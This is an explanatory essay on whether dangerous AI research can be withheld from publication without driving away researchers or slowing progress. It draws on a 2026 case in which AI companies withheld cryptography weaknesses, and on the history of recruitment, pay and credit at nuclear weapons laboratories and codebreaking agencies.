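# Can dangerous AI research stay unpublished without losing researchers and progress?

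## What does publishing do for researchers, and what does withholding AI research involve?

Scientists normally publish what they find. A published paper establishes who made a discovery, lets colleagues check the result and build on it, and gives future employers work to judge. But some results could do serious harm if everyone had them, so researchers who find them have a reason not to publish, even though their careers depend on publishing. Nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreaking agencies have employed scientists in this position for decades, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now do too.

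On 5 December 2026 two of those companies, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, announced jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, limited who could see the findings, and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also did not name the researchers, who would normally gain professional recognition for a new attack on widely used cryptography.

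Hazardous capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, or uses them to find something, in a way that could cause serious harm if widely known. Withholding it means not openly publishing a finding, or the part that lets others reproduce it, either temporarily or indefinitely.

### Four jobs that publication does

Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, a founding essay in the sociology of science, held that the goal of science is to extend certified knowledge and described four norms that serve it. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", in a non-political sense, means that discoveries belong to the community. Disinterestedness comes from institutional control. Scientists may have any private motives, but the profession penalises them for putting those motives ahead of the truth. Organised scepticism means suspending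 judgement until the evidence is in.

If discoveries belong to everyone, the discoverer keeps only recognition. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs ever had a say in who used it. Merton thought this explained why scientists fight so hard over priority, or recognition for being first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. *The reward system of science*, a later paper on Merton's framework, counts material as well as symbolic rewards as recognition. Merton wrote that recognition is "contingent upon publication". Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, kept important discoveries private. Merton cited the novelist Aldous Huxley, who admired Cavendish's genius but still found such a man "selfish and anti-social". According to Merton, scientists condemn suppression even when nobody gains by it. The essay makes no exception for discoveries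 suppressed because they are dangerous, although Merton later added a footnote observing that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of what their work could do.

Scientists also keep secrets in ordinary research. Mallick's *Counter Norms*, a university lecture on how scientists depart from Merton's ideals, describes researchers who guard their newest findings so they can be first to publish or patent them. That secrecy ends when the paper appears, but a scientist who withholds a result because it is hazardous may never publish it.

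Publication also spreads results, so others can build on them instead of repeating them. In *Removing Knowledge*, a historian's study of the US classification system, Galison (2004) mentions radio astronomers who worked out important facts about their own best instruments from scratch, then learned that US intelligence agencies had long known those facts.

Publishing also exposes errors. Merton wrote that fellow experts police scientists' work to a degree perhaps unmatched in any other field, and he credited this scrutiny with the near absence of fraud. Few people would now be so confident about fraud, but scrutiny does catch errors, and secret work gets less of it. Galison argues that the US government spent billions of dollars on projects, including the atomic airplane and the X-ray laser, that could not have survived open international review. In the cryptography case, *OpenAI and Anthropic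 say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outsiders learned the result was sound from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who told the *Financial Times* "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The US National Security Agency (NSA) had briefed the centre. That check was probably competent, but everyone else has to take Whitehouse's word for it, and nobody outside a small circle can look for a mistake or a better version of the attack.

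Finally, publications show employers what someone can do. Under Merton's norm of universalism, scientific careers should be open to talent, and an employer who has never worked with a candidate needs some evidence of it. Anyone in the field can read a candidate's papers. A researcher who has spent five years on secret work can offer only references from colleagues who may not describe the work.

### Degrees of withholding

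The mildest form of withholding is delay, where researchers publish the full finding once someone has fixed whatever it threatens. They lose little unless another group publishes first. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government on "what to disclose and when", which leaves room for them to publish more later. Government secrets often have an end date too. According to the handbook that Galison quotes, US defence officials should keep information secret for less than ten years unless they can justify a longer term.

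Discoverers can go further by announcing a result but omitting the methods others would need to reproduce it, as the two companies did. US nuclear officials have done this very precisely. By Galison's account, scientists in 1950 could state that a neutron hitting certain isotopes of uranium or plutonium might release a gamma ray, but not how likely the reaction was. In 1979 the Department of Energy released a one-sentence description of how a fission explosion ignites the fuel in a hydrogen bomb, with a note that any elaboration would be classified. Galison doubts that such omissions keep information secret for long, because facts do not stay separate from the theory around them. He likens the practice to making an image unreadable by removing its vital pixels one at a time. Announcing a result also tells rivals that a weakness exists, which gives them good reason to look for it.

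With restricted circulation, researchers write up their work in full for a limited readership. Internal publication, in journals, reports and conferences open only to cleared readers or employees, still gives them some credit and criticism, but from fewer people. Organisations often also compartmentalise secret work, so that each person knows only the part their task needs. The more compartments there are, the fewer colleagues can use a result or catch a mistake in it.

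Classification legally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Galison describes how, at the US Department of Defense, an official with the authority to classify asks whether the government owns, produced or controls the information, whether it falls in a regulated field such as weapons or cryptology, and what disclosure would do. Information is marked Confidential if disclosure is expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Any later document that draws on the information takes on its marking, which is why there were almost 33 million derivative decisions in 2001 alongside 260,678 original ones. Nuclear weapons information needs no such decision, because the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 make it secret from the moment someone writes it down, even if the writer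 has no clearance and thought of it alone. AI has no such rule, and a finding that a company makes with its own money and models does not clearly count as information the government owns, produced or controls.

The most extreme form of withholding is not doing the research at all. That leaves no result to leak, but also none to warn people with. Anthropic and OpenAI defended their own testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in that conclusion, and they do not apply it to everyone, since both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

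One organisation can use several of these degrees of withholding at once. Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a different branch of the subject, while it held back the weaknesses. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) describes the lattice discovery as a theoretical method that could one day help break encryption.

### Findings, models and algorithmic insights

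Withholding a finding is different from withholding a model. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. A company can publish a method and keep the weights, or release the weights and say little about how it made them. In the cryptography case, the companies withheld both the findings and the models that produced them, and the two restrictions depend on each other. If an equally capable model reaches the public without effective safeguards, its users may find the same weaknesses within weeks, even if the original researchers keep their findings secret.

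Findings about AI itself raise a further problem. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, define algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They sort them by the stage at which they apply:

- Training insights improve a model before or during its main training. Examples are the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and better ways of cleaning data at scale.
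- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training, is the best-known case.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its task, for instance by having it reason in steps before it answers.

The definition leaves out weights, raw data, computing hardware and general knowledge that is already public. The ideas that remain are still very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

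Ideas such as training recipes are harder to contain than model weights because they have no single location. A company can keep its weights on guarded servers and ban them from laptops, which removes whole classes of attack. A thief can get a training recipe from code, internal documents or the people who devised it, and many staff need the recipe to do their jobs. Outsiders can infer some insights from a product's behaviour, and anyone who obtains the weights may be able to extract others. Some valuable ideas are also brief enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at RAND's May 2025 workshop, which gathered the views of 20 specialists, pointed out that something as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

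Stolen weights give a thief an immediate capability, but one limited to what that model can do. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Part of the insight may also be tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and contact with experts and which written descriptions do not fully convey. The thief would not get that from a stolen document, but might get it by hiring the right engineer.

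### Commercial secrecy and secrecy for safety

Companies kept technical secrets long before anyone worried about dangerous AI. Merton saw a plain conflict between common ownership in science and private property in technology, and quoted an 1897 US court ruling that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". Companies keep secrets in much the same way as governments. Galison recounts that Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, wrote a study of security classification for the Department of Energy but could find no principles on which to base the practice, so he turned to trade secret law. In both systems, the information must actually be secret, the holder must share it only with those who need it, and outsiders must be unable to work it out easily. The systems differ mainly in that trade secret law protects profits, while classification protects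 national security.

A single policy can therefore serve both purposes, and an outsider often cannot tell which one motivated the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss protecting insights as both a commercial and a national security matter. They add that the spread of a broad improvement in AI usually hurts the company that made it, while its net effect on society is "a complex and highly contested question". So a safety justification is easier to believe when a company withholds a specific attack on encryption than when it withholds a general method of training models more cheaply. It also matters whom the company tells. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses they found to the government, which could warn people to change their systems, whereas a company with a purely commercial secret has no reason to tell anyone.

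### Three tests for secret research

A weapons laboratory and an AI company can be compared on three questions: whether researchers come and stay, whether the work stays good and fast, and how much lead time secrecy gains. Secrecy takes away credit for being first and the public record that employers read, so an organisation that withholds research has to offer researchers something else. It also limits the spread of results and the exposure of errors, which can make the work slower and worse. Lead time is the period between a secret discovery and the moment others have the same result. It can end through a leak or through independent rediscovery, when a second group reaches the result without access to the first group's work.

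Withholding research on a weakness helps only if someone uses the extra time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that do not share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027. ABC News reports that US and British authorities have set a goal of the start of 2031 for the wider change. The weaknesses therefore have to stay secret for months to protect the companies and for years to protect everyone else. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, but they withheld the dates, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the discoveries were.

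### Gaps in the historical record

The history of secret science is relevant to all three tests, but the surviving evidence is lopsided, and much of it is still sealed. Galison estimated in 2004 that the US government had released about 1.1 billion of roughly 1.6 billion historically valuable pages at least 25 years old. Expert estimates for newer material differed by several orders of magnitude. The National Research Council estimated in 1995 that the Department of Energy alone held 280 million classified pages, which its reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to read. Page counts don't measure discoveries, but they show how small a sample historians have.

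Laboratory directors, official historians and retired staff wrote much of the public material on secret research. They knew the work, and most of them had stayed. People who turned down a secret job, or left one in frustration, had less to write about and often less freedom to write it, so accounts of recruitment and morale probably overrepresent people who were content.

The hardest gap to correct concerns lead time. Quist compared state secrets with the recipe for Coca-Cola and remarked that if a national security secret had been kept equally well, we probably would not know of it. Historians can measure a lead only after the secret has come out, so the known cases will tend to understate how long secrets can last. They can also overstate a lead, because a foreign weapons programme or intelligence service that rediscovers a secret has strong reason not to reveal it. A lead that looks like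 ten years in the open literature may really have been two.

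## How did secret laboratories recruit and keep scientists who could not publish?

Secret laboratories have usually found enough good scientists, but in very different ways. Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory in New Mexico, could tell recruits that Germany might get the bomb first. The American weapons laboratories of the Cold War offered good pay and equipment that few universities could match. Codebreaking agencies hired mathematicians so young that they had little reputation to give up. The Soviet government sent scientists to closed cities whether or not they wanted to go. An AI company could copy some of these methods, but not those that require a war or a police state.

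### Los Alamos during and after the war

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, began recruiting in late 1942. Scientists would have to live on an isolated army post, more or less until the war ended, and could not travel freely. In a 1954 letter answering charges against his loyalty, Oppenheimer recalled that these terms disturbed many scientists and even more of their families. But he wrote that almost all of the scientists saw that the work might decide the war, and that "most of those with whom I talked came to Los Alamos". Their prospective colleagues were another attraction. Hans Bethe ran the theoretical division, and Richard Feynman led one of its groups in his mid-twenties.

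Giving up publication was a smaller sacrifice for these recruits than it would have been in peacetime. Many of their rivals were also doing secret war work, so few people could get ahead by publishing, and most expected to return to open physics when the war ended.

Some physicists still refused to join, set conditions, or left. Isidor Rabi stayed at the radar laboratory in Massachusetts and came to Los Alamos only as a consultant, partly because he did not want three centuries of physics to culminate in a bomb. He and Robert Bacher also opposed a plan to make the scientists army officers, and the army dropped it. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, refused to work on the project. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and is the only scientist widely known to have quit for that reason before the war ended. Other staff had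 no choice because they were drafted soldiers with technical training whom the army assigned to Los Alamos. There were about 1,800 of them by 1945.

After Japan surrendered, the staff fell from more than 3,000 to around 1,000. Most of the senior scientists went back to universities, where they could publish and choose their own problems. Secrecy was one reason they left, but the housing was also poor, and for months nobody knew whether the laboratory had a future. Yet people had stayed under much the same secrecy rules during the war. Another emergency, the Korean War, brought some of them back. Bethe declined to join the hydrogen bomb effort in 1949 but worked on it after the fighting began in 1950.

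### The weapons laboratories in the Cold War

The US government opened a second weapons design laboratory in 1952 at Livermore, California. The University of California managed both laboratories, so weapons designers worked for a university. Livermore's first director, Herbert York, was 30, and many of the early staff came straight from graduate school at Berkeley. According to *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000), American scientists accepted secrecy as a practical and patriotic response to the Cold War, and the laboratories built a community for them with its own secret conferences and publications.

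The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson lived among Livermore's scientists in the late 1980s and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). Gusterson, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, found that the scientists' politics varied. Some designers were liberals, and some had opposed the Vietnam War. Many had compared Livermore with a university or an ordinary company when they took the job. Livermore appealed to them because it paid better than a university, spared them the pressure to win grants and publish papers, and offered more interesting physics than most industrial work. Few had thought hard about the ethics of weapons beforehand. They learned on the job to see the bombs as devices that kept the peace by never being used.

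The best numbers come from the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), known as the Chiles Commission. Congress created it because the end of the Cold War had changed weapons work so much that the laboratories might struggle to attract the next generation. The Commission surveyed scientists, engineers and technicians at the weapons laboratories and plants, as well as staff at the Department of Energy, and 53% responded (5,733 people). They rated the importance of 24 features of a job from 1 to 10. Interesting and challenging work came first, at 8.8, just ahead of benefits, job security, pay and being treated with respect. The opportunity to publish scored 5.2, lower than a relaxed dress code.

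That average includes many people who would not expect to publish in any job. Technicians rated publishing 4.2 and engineers 4.8, but scientists rated it 6.8 and staff with doctorates 7.3. More than half of those with doctorates rated it 8 or higher. The Commission concluded that the opportunity to publish matters for hiring and keeping them.

These scientists could still publish some of their work. Staff at Los Alamos and at Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons, gave their employers an average score of 7.2 for providing the opportunity to publish. Livermore's staff gave 6.6. At all three laboratories, this score was higher than the one staff gave for how important publishing was to them. The survey covered people who had chosen to stay under these conditions, so it cannot show how they would have reacted to a complete ban.

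Open research was much of the laboratories' work. Of about 6,900 employees at Los Alamos in 1998, only some 2,200 were scientists, engineers and technicians in the weapons programme. At Livermore, 1,700 of 6,400 were. The laboratory directors told the Commission the weapons programme depended on this broader base. Among scientists across the weapons complex, 47% said they could stay in the programme only if they also did other work, although the question did not separate those who wanted the variety from those who needed the funding. Jill Trewhella argued at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *National Laboratories and Universities* (2005) that scientists in classified work should also compete for grants and publish openly. Trewhella thought this would check the quality of their ideas and make the career more attractive.

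Few people quit. Excluding retirements and layoffs, Los Alamos lost 2.1% of its staff in 1998, Livermore 2.0% and Sandia 2.9%. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, put turnover among staff with critical skills at 3.92% for 2000 to 2003, including retirements. Still, in 2001 a panel on the nuclear stockpile chaired by John Foster told the Senate of "deep morale and personnel problems" in the weapons programme. When the Chiles Commission asked staff what one thing they would change, they mostly complained about management and outside oversight, along with unstable budgets and too few people. Limits on publishing were not among the main complaints.

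The laboratories had more trouble recruiting. From 1993 to 1996 Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions while more than 400 left, largely because the programme was shrinking. By the time of the Commission's report, Livermore had 56 weapons designers, 22 of them over 50 and only three under 35. A new designer had to work with an experienced one for five years or more to become fully capable, so the effects of a hiring gap could last longer than the budget cut that caused it.

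Classification also narrowed the pool of recruits. Weapons work required US citizenship, and foreign students made up from a third to two fifths or more of graduate enrolment in the fields that the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise cited. GAO found that recruits who qualified were waiting one to two years for a security clearance, during which they could not do the work that had attracted them. Most sites gave them unclassified research in the meantime. By 2003 the sites had largely made up for earlier years of low recruitment. Five sites for which GAO had figures hired 2,122 people with critical skills over four years and lost 1,094.

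### Mathematicians at the NSA and GCHQ

The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, recruit mathematicians early in their careers. The NSA runs summer programmes for students and gives new mathematicians a few years of courses and rotating assignments. Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973, aged 22, after leaving graduate work in number theory at Oxford. Someone that age has few publications and no academic post to give up. Ten years later they may be an excellent cryptographer but have almost no published work to show a university, so early hiring also makes it harder to leave.

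The agencies could once offer problems that existed almost nowhere else. Before the 1970s very few people outside government worked on serious cryptography, so a mathematician who wanted to work on codes had few other places to go. Technology companies now compete for the same skills. In January 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA was losing roughly 6% of its science and mathematics staff a year, and a higher share of its hackers, partly because private companies paid more. That was well above the rate at which people were quitting the weapons laboratories in 1998.

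Some mathematicians have tried to make working for intelligence agencies disreputable. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of NSA and GCHQ surveillance in 2013, Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago urged the American Mathematical Society to cut its ties with the NSA. In Britain, Tom Leinster of the University of Edinburgh asked whether mathematicians should cooperate with GCHQ. Neither appeal led to a large boycott. Both men objected to what the agencies did with mathematics, so letting the agencies' mathematicians publish would not have met their objections.

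### The Soviet closed cities

The Soviet Union put its first nuclear weapons design laboratory in the town of Sarov, which it fenced off, removed from maps and renamed Arzamas-16. Scientists there had better housing, food and pay than most Soviet citizens, but they needed permission to leave. Many also believed that their country needed the bomb, so it is hard to tell how much the privileges motivated them. Andrei Sakharov, later the country's best-known dissident, had turned down earlier invitations to join the nuclear programme. In 1948 the government put him in a group working on the hydrogen bomb. "No one asked whether or not I wanted to take part," he wrote in his memoirs, but he added that the energy he brought to the work was his own.

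Refusing to work on the Soviet bomb was dangerous. Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading physicist, quarrelled with the project's police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and left the project in 1945. The government removed him from his own institute the next year. Fear kept Lev Landau doing difficult calculations for the bomb while Stalin lived, but he stopped soon after Stalin died, telling a colleague that he was no longer afraid.

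Soviet weapons scientists kept their privileges only as long as the state could fund them. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian government often failed to pay weapons scientists for months at a time. In 1996 the director of the second weapons laboratory, Vladimir Nechai, killed himself during one of these crises. The United States, Japan and the European Union feared that unpaid designers would sell their skills abroad, so they helped set up a centre in Moscow to pay them for civilian research. Some of these scientists could afford to stay because of their pay from this open research.

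### Part-time secrecy

Academics can also do secret work without making a career of it. JASON, a group of American scientists, has advised the US government on defence problems since its founding around 1960. Its members are mostly university professors with security clearances. They meet for several weeks each summer to work on classified and unclassified studies, then go back to their laboratories and publish as usual. The government gets advice from people who would never take a full-time secret job. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise noted that officials in charge of the nuclear stockpile sometimes asked JASON to review their research programme.

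GCHQ runs a more formal version of this arrangement at the Heilbronn Institute, which it set up with the University of Bristol in 2005. Research fellows there spend half their time on classified problems and half on their own mathematics. They can publish their own work, so a fellow who leaves after three years still has a publication record.

Scientists who do secret work part-time can still face political opposition to it. In 1971 the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War, revealed that JASON members had helped design an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese infiltration. Protesters confronted them at universities in the United States and Europe. Unlike full-time weapons designers, who worked behind a fence among people who had made the same choice, JASON members had to return to campuses where many colleagues and students had not. Part-time arrangements also suit advice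 and self-contained problems better than work that needs a large team every day.

### What is permission to publish worth?

Economists have tried to measure how much pay scientists will give up to publish. Comparing salaries at open and secretive employers can mislead, because open employers may attract better scientists, who would earn more anyway. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs, most of them before they had started the job they chose. The 66 who had at least two research offers received 166 in all, of which 123 had the details needed for the salary analysis.

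In simplified form, Stern estimated

ln(salary) = *a* + *b* × (1 if the job allows publishing, 0 if it does not) + other factors

where *a* is a separate constant for each scientist. It absorbs ability and everything else that is the same across one person's offers, so *b* reflects only the differences between those offers. Stern's estimate of *b* was −0.27. A job that allowed publishing therefore paid about 24% less than one that did not, close to the 25% that Stern gives as a summary. Seen from the other side, secretive employers paid about 31% more. A biologist with a $60,000 offer from a firm that allowed publishing could expect roughly $79,000 from one that forbade it. When Stern left out the personal constants, the effect vanished, which suggests that the abler scientists were getting offers that were both better paid and more open.

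This well-known estimate is uncertain. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so it probably rests on about a dozen that did not. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. It remained after he controlled for stock options, promotion prospects and the type of employer, but jobs that ban publishing may be worse in other ways that the survey missed. Stern also warned that biologists with doctorates might care more about open science than most researchers do.

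An average can also hide people who would take the secret job for no extra pay. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. The difference between a person's answers is the price they put on publishing. Prices varied widely, and some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) used data on more than 1,900 PhD candidates across science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

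These results are consistent with Stern's. A secretive employer only has to persuade enough of the scientists who mind not publishing the least, and they tend to seek out such jobs on their own. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about academic-style science, and more about salary and access to resources, than those who wanted university careers. Gusterson's weapons designers, who were relieved not to have to compete to publish, fit that description well.

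The scientists most willing to accept a publishing ban may not be the ones a secret laboratory most wants. Respondents who rated themselves highly able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also expected higher salaries whether or not they could publish. Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, an earlier version of the study, concluded that such scientists cost no less than others when they are allowed to publish, and more when they are not. A laboratory that bans publishing can probably fill its posts at ordinary salaries, but it will have to pay extra for its best people or do without some of them. This evidence comes from hypothetical choices and partly from self-rated ability, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

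Scientists' reasons for wanting to publish also matter. Some want recognition from their peers, which an employer might provide in other ways, such as patents or internal prizes. Others publish to get a better job later. Sauermann and Roach point out that if these scientists accept less pay so that they can publish, they may ask for more in a few years, or leave. By the same logic, a secret employer that takes away scientists' future job prospects may have to promise them longer employment in return. The weapons staff surveyed by the Chiles Commission considered job security one of the most important features of a job, and many complained that they no longer had it.

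### Captive skills and moral objections

Turnover at the weapons laboratories is low partly because staff lack alternatives. An American who designs nuclear warheads can legally do so only for the US government, at Los Alamos or Livermore. Staff with more marketable skills were harder to keep. In July 2000, according to GAO, Los Alamos told the government that it was struggling to recruit computer scientists and that they were leaving at twice the rate of other workers. The next month it got permission to raise their salaries and pay hiring bonuses. A later RAND report on the nuclear workforce also described private companies as fierce competitors that sometimes wanted the same people and paid them more. AI researchers are much more like those computer scientists than warhead designers, because several rich companies want their skills. An AI company that bans publication therefore cannot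 count on turnover as low as the weapons laboratories' 2%.

When the Chiles Commission surveyed weapons staff, 44% of those under 30 said they planned to do nuclear weapons work until they retired, compared with 84% of those over 51. The gap shows that secret laboratories are most likely to lose people early, while they can still build a career somewhere else. It does not prove that the younger generation was less loyal, because older staff were nearer to retirement and those who disliked the work had already had time to leave.

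The effect of moral objections is harder to measure. In the mid-1980s thousands of American academics pledged to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The organisers said the signers included more than half the faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments. The pledge reduced the number of university scientists who would help, but the research continued, much of it at Livermore and other laboratories whose staff had not signed. Peter Hagelstein, a young Livermore physicist whose ideas were central to the X-ray laser, had hoped to build such a laser for medicine and was uneasy about weapons work. He left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1986.

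By the late 1990s, recruiters were more likely to meet indifference than hostility. The Chiles Commission interviewed students and staff at universities where the laboratories had traditionally recruited. It heard no hostility to nuclear weapons work, but most students knew very little about it. Placement officers advised recruiters to teach a cutting-edge class or work with student groups to overcome the impression that "bombs are passé".

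## How was secret work credited?

Scientists in secret jobs still wanted recognition, and their employers found ways to give it without releasing the work. The US national laboratories had what Westwick called a "classified community", with secret conferences, secret publications and interlocking committees. A physicist or mathematician could build a whole career inside such a community, but the reputation they earned there was hard to show to anyone without a clearance.

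### From a report to a promotion

Researchers usually first shared a secret result in an internal report, which might reach only a few dozen people if the subject was tightly compartmentalised. Reports were also easy to overlook because there were so many. Galison argues that the classified literature is very probably larger than the holdings of the Library of Congress. To become known outside their own programme, authors needed an outlet that selected good work and sent it to cleared readers elsewhere.

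Researchers could publish secret work in the *Journal of Defense Research*, which the Pentagon's advanced research agency, now called DARPA, launched in 1969 for papers classified Confidential or Secret. In 1984 a Pentagon board tried to close the journal, partly as a security risk. The deputy secretary of defense asked the Defense Science Board (1985), a scientific advisory body, for a second opinion. Its task force reported that editors had invited 60% of the articles. Cleared reviewers rejected 32% of papers, accepted 20% unchanged and accepted 48% with changes. A government official overseeing the research contract also had to clear each paper, so a good paper could still be rejected on security grounds. The journal distributed about 1,200 copies in 1985.

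The journal invited most of its articles but still had a rejection rate of nearly a third, so the reviewing was probably more than a formality. The task force members were defence scientists and engineers themselves, many of whom already knew the journal, and they met only once. They called it the only refereed classified journal that Pentagon researchers had, and the deputy secretary kept it open.

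At classified conferences, authors could explain their work to people from other laboratories and answer questions. From 1952, for example, researchers in the secret US programme on controlled fusion met to compare results from Princeton, Los Alamos, Livermore and elsewhere. Nuclear weapons designers and the people who write weapons simulation codes still hold classified conferences. A good talk could make a young scientist known to the senior people who chose members for advisory committees.

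Committee members read secret work from several programmes and advised officials on which work to fund. Some scientists sat on more than one committee, so a reputation earned in one programme could spread to others. The mathematician John von Neumann consulted for Los Alamos, joined the main advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and led an influential Air Force study of long-range missiles the next year. Von Neumann was already famous, but a seat could matter more to someone with few publications. The government often announced who sat on a committee even when it kept the advice secret.

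Promotion was the simplest step, because managers had clearances and could read a scientist's work themselves, so they did not need a publication list or letters from outside experts. But the people who decided on promotions often also influenced which projects got money and who spoke at meetings, so a scientist they lost confidence in had few other places to seek recognition.

Some groups also had much less review than this account implies. Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at Los Alamos and Sandia for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990), which the Los Alamos Study Group quotes at length on its page *Working with Secrets*. A young weapons designer told Rosenthal that nobody outside the group checked its work, saying, "There's no jury." The designer was unhappy and hoped to leave, so this may not be typical. Still, a laboratory can have journals and conferences that some of its staff rarely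 use.

### Journals and prizes at the NSA

The NSA built a similar community for codebreakers. It published the *NSA Technical Journal* from 1956 to 1980, according to *NSA Technical Journals* on The Black Vault, an archive of released government documents. In 1974 it added *Cryptolog*, a lighter magazine that mixed technical articles with history and argument. *Cryptolog* ran to 136 issues and well over a thousand articles, according to The Black Vault's *Cryptolog Issues*. The agency has since released them all, but too late to help most of their authors find another job.

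NSA mathematicians also had their own learned society, which dates from 1957. *The Crypto-Mathematics Institute (CMI)* (2003), an NSA staff newsletter article leaked by Edward Snowden, describes its honours. The institute has run an essay contest since 1959. Judges assess research papers by what they add to the general theory of the subject, and papers on applications by how inventively they use mathematics to solve a specific problem. The institute has named a mathematician of the year since 1978 and given a teaching award since 1997. Its hall of fame for retired mathematicians had 93 members in 2003, including some from allied agencies and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research contractor, so a mathematician's reputation could reach beyond the NSA.

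A second article, NSA's *The Crypto-Mathematics Institute (CMI)* (2004), lists the institute's monthly seminar and newsletter, its annual lunch for new mathematicians, and its all-day classified conference, Mathfest. The institute had also just helped host a talk by Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA encryption system. NSA mathematicians could therefore hear from a leading researcher who published openly, although they could not describe their own secret work in return.

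The institute's officers wrote both articles to interest colleagues, so neither is good evidence of how much mathematicians valued the prizes. But the essay contest had run for 45 years by 2004, which suggests that enough mathematicians cared about it to enter and judge it.

### A classified journal for cybersecurity

In 2013 US intelligence agencies created the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, or JSCoRE. Its sponsors gave their reasons in *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)*, a web page of NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Researchers doing non-public cybersecurity work had no secure, respected journal to publish in, and the sponsors thought that science advances best with peer review and wide circulation. SoS-VO's announcement for researchers, *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)*, also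 listed recognition for individual contributors as an aim. The agencies evidently thought that internal reports alone did not give researchers enough credit.

JSCoRE's editors take submissions until 11 July each year and hold later papers for the following year. Readers with security clearances find the journal on two classified computer networks. A yearly deadline may suit a long study, but it is slow for a newly discovered software flaw, which someone else may find or fix within months. The sponsors called JSCoRE the first of its kind, which may be true for cybersecurity, but the *Journal of Defense Research* had offered secret peer review more than 40 years earlier.

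The NSA released the contents pages of the first three volumes in 2018 after a freedom of information request. According to *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity* (2018), in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News, the agency had blacked out many of the titles, and the rest revealed little about the research. One visible title was "Flexible Adaptive Policy Enforcement for Cross Domain Solutions". The NSA also withheld the title of a paper on the internet of things, although GAO had already cited it in a public report. Researchers can hardly list a paper on a CV if an agency treats even its title as secret.

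Authors in the older defence journal did not become widely known either. When the Federation of American Scientists (2010) posted the contents pages from its first decade, it remarked that most of the authors' names were unfamiliar. The exceptions included the physicist Richard Garwin, who also had a long public career. One organisation's impression is only a rough test of fame, but the journal was never likely to make anyone famous. The 1985 task force even recommended dropping its unclassified abstracts because it thought they served little purpose, although they were the part of a paper that an author could most easily have shown to an outsider.

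### Credit by word of mouth

Nuclear weapons designers relied less on journals than codebreakers did. In *The Death of the Authors of Death* (2003), Gusterson described how they worked as collective authors and built their reputations largely by word of mouth. A warhead's designation, such as W87, does not include its designer's name. People in the laboratory knew who had solved a hard problem or made a bad mistake, but the public did not.

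Large teams made credit hard to divide in any case. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), an anthropologist's account of several years at Los Alamos, describes nuclear tests that took years to prepare and involved hundreds of people. Designers chose what to test, but they needed engineers, machinists, drillers and measurement specialists to carry out the tests. No one understood the whole operation. Designers had the most influence over the research programme, so they were probably the best placed to become known for its successes.

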